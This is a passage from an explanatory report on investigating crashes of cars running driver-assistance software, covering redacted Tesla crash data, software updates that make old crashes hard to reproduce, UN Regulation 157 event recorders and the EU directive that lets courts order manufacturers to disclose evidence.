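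The public can't tell who was at fault in a crash from a record that lists driver assistance as "engaged". In a Texas crash, Tesla's data showed that the car was travelling at 104 mph (167 km/h) with driver assistance on, while police initially believed that the driver had suffered a medical emergency. Electrek points out that the redacted record fits several explanations, including that the software may have contributed or that an unconscious driver may have been pressing the accelerator. Detailed pedal and steering data could help distinguish between these. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA in June about "dangerous gaps" in the safety data the agency collects.

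Updates make old crashes harder to investigate. To reproduce the overtaking crash, an expert would need a similar car with the same software version, map and settings. A trial can begin years after a crash, as the Benavides trial did after six years. By then, other cars of that model may have had dozens of updates and may wait for a different gap in traffic before overtaking. Only the manufacturer is likely to have kept a working copy of the old version.

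For Level 3 lane-keeping systems, UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that stores when the system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. Investigators must also be able to identify the software running at the time. In the overtaking example, a similar record for Level 2 cars could have shown the driver and the court that the crash happened under a new software version. The court would still need the manufacturer's records to learn that the gap had changed from six seconds to four.

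The EU's new directive lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence to injured people. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already on the road remain under the older rules.
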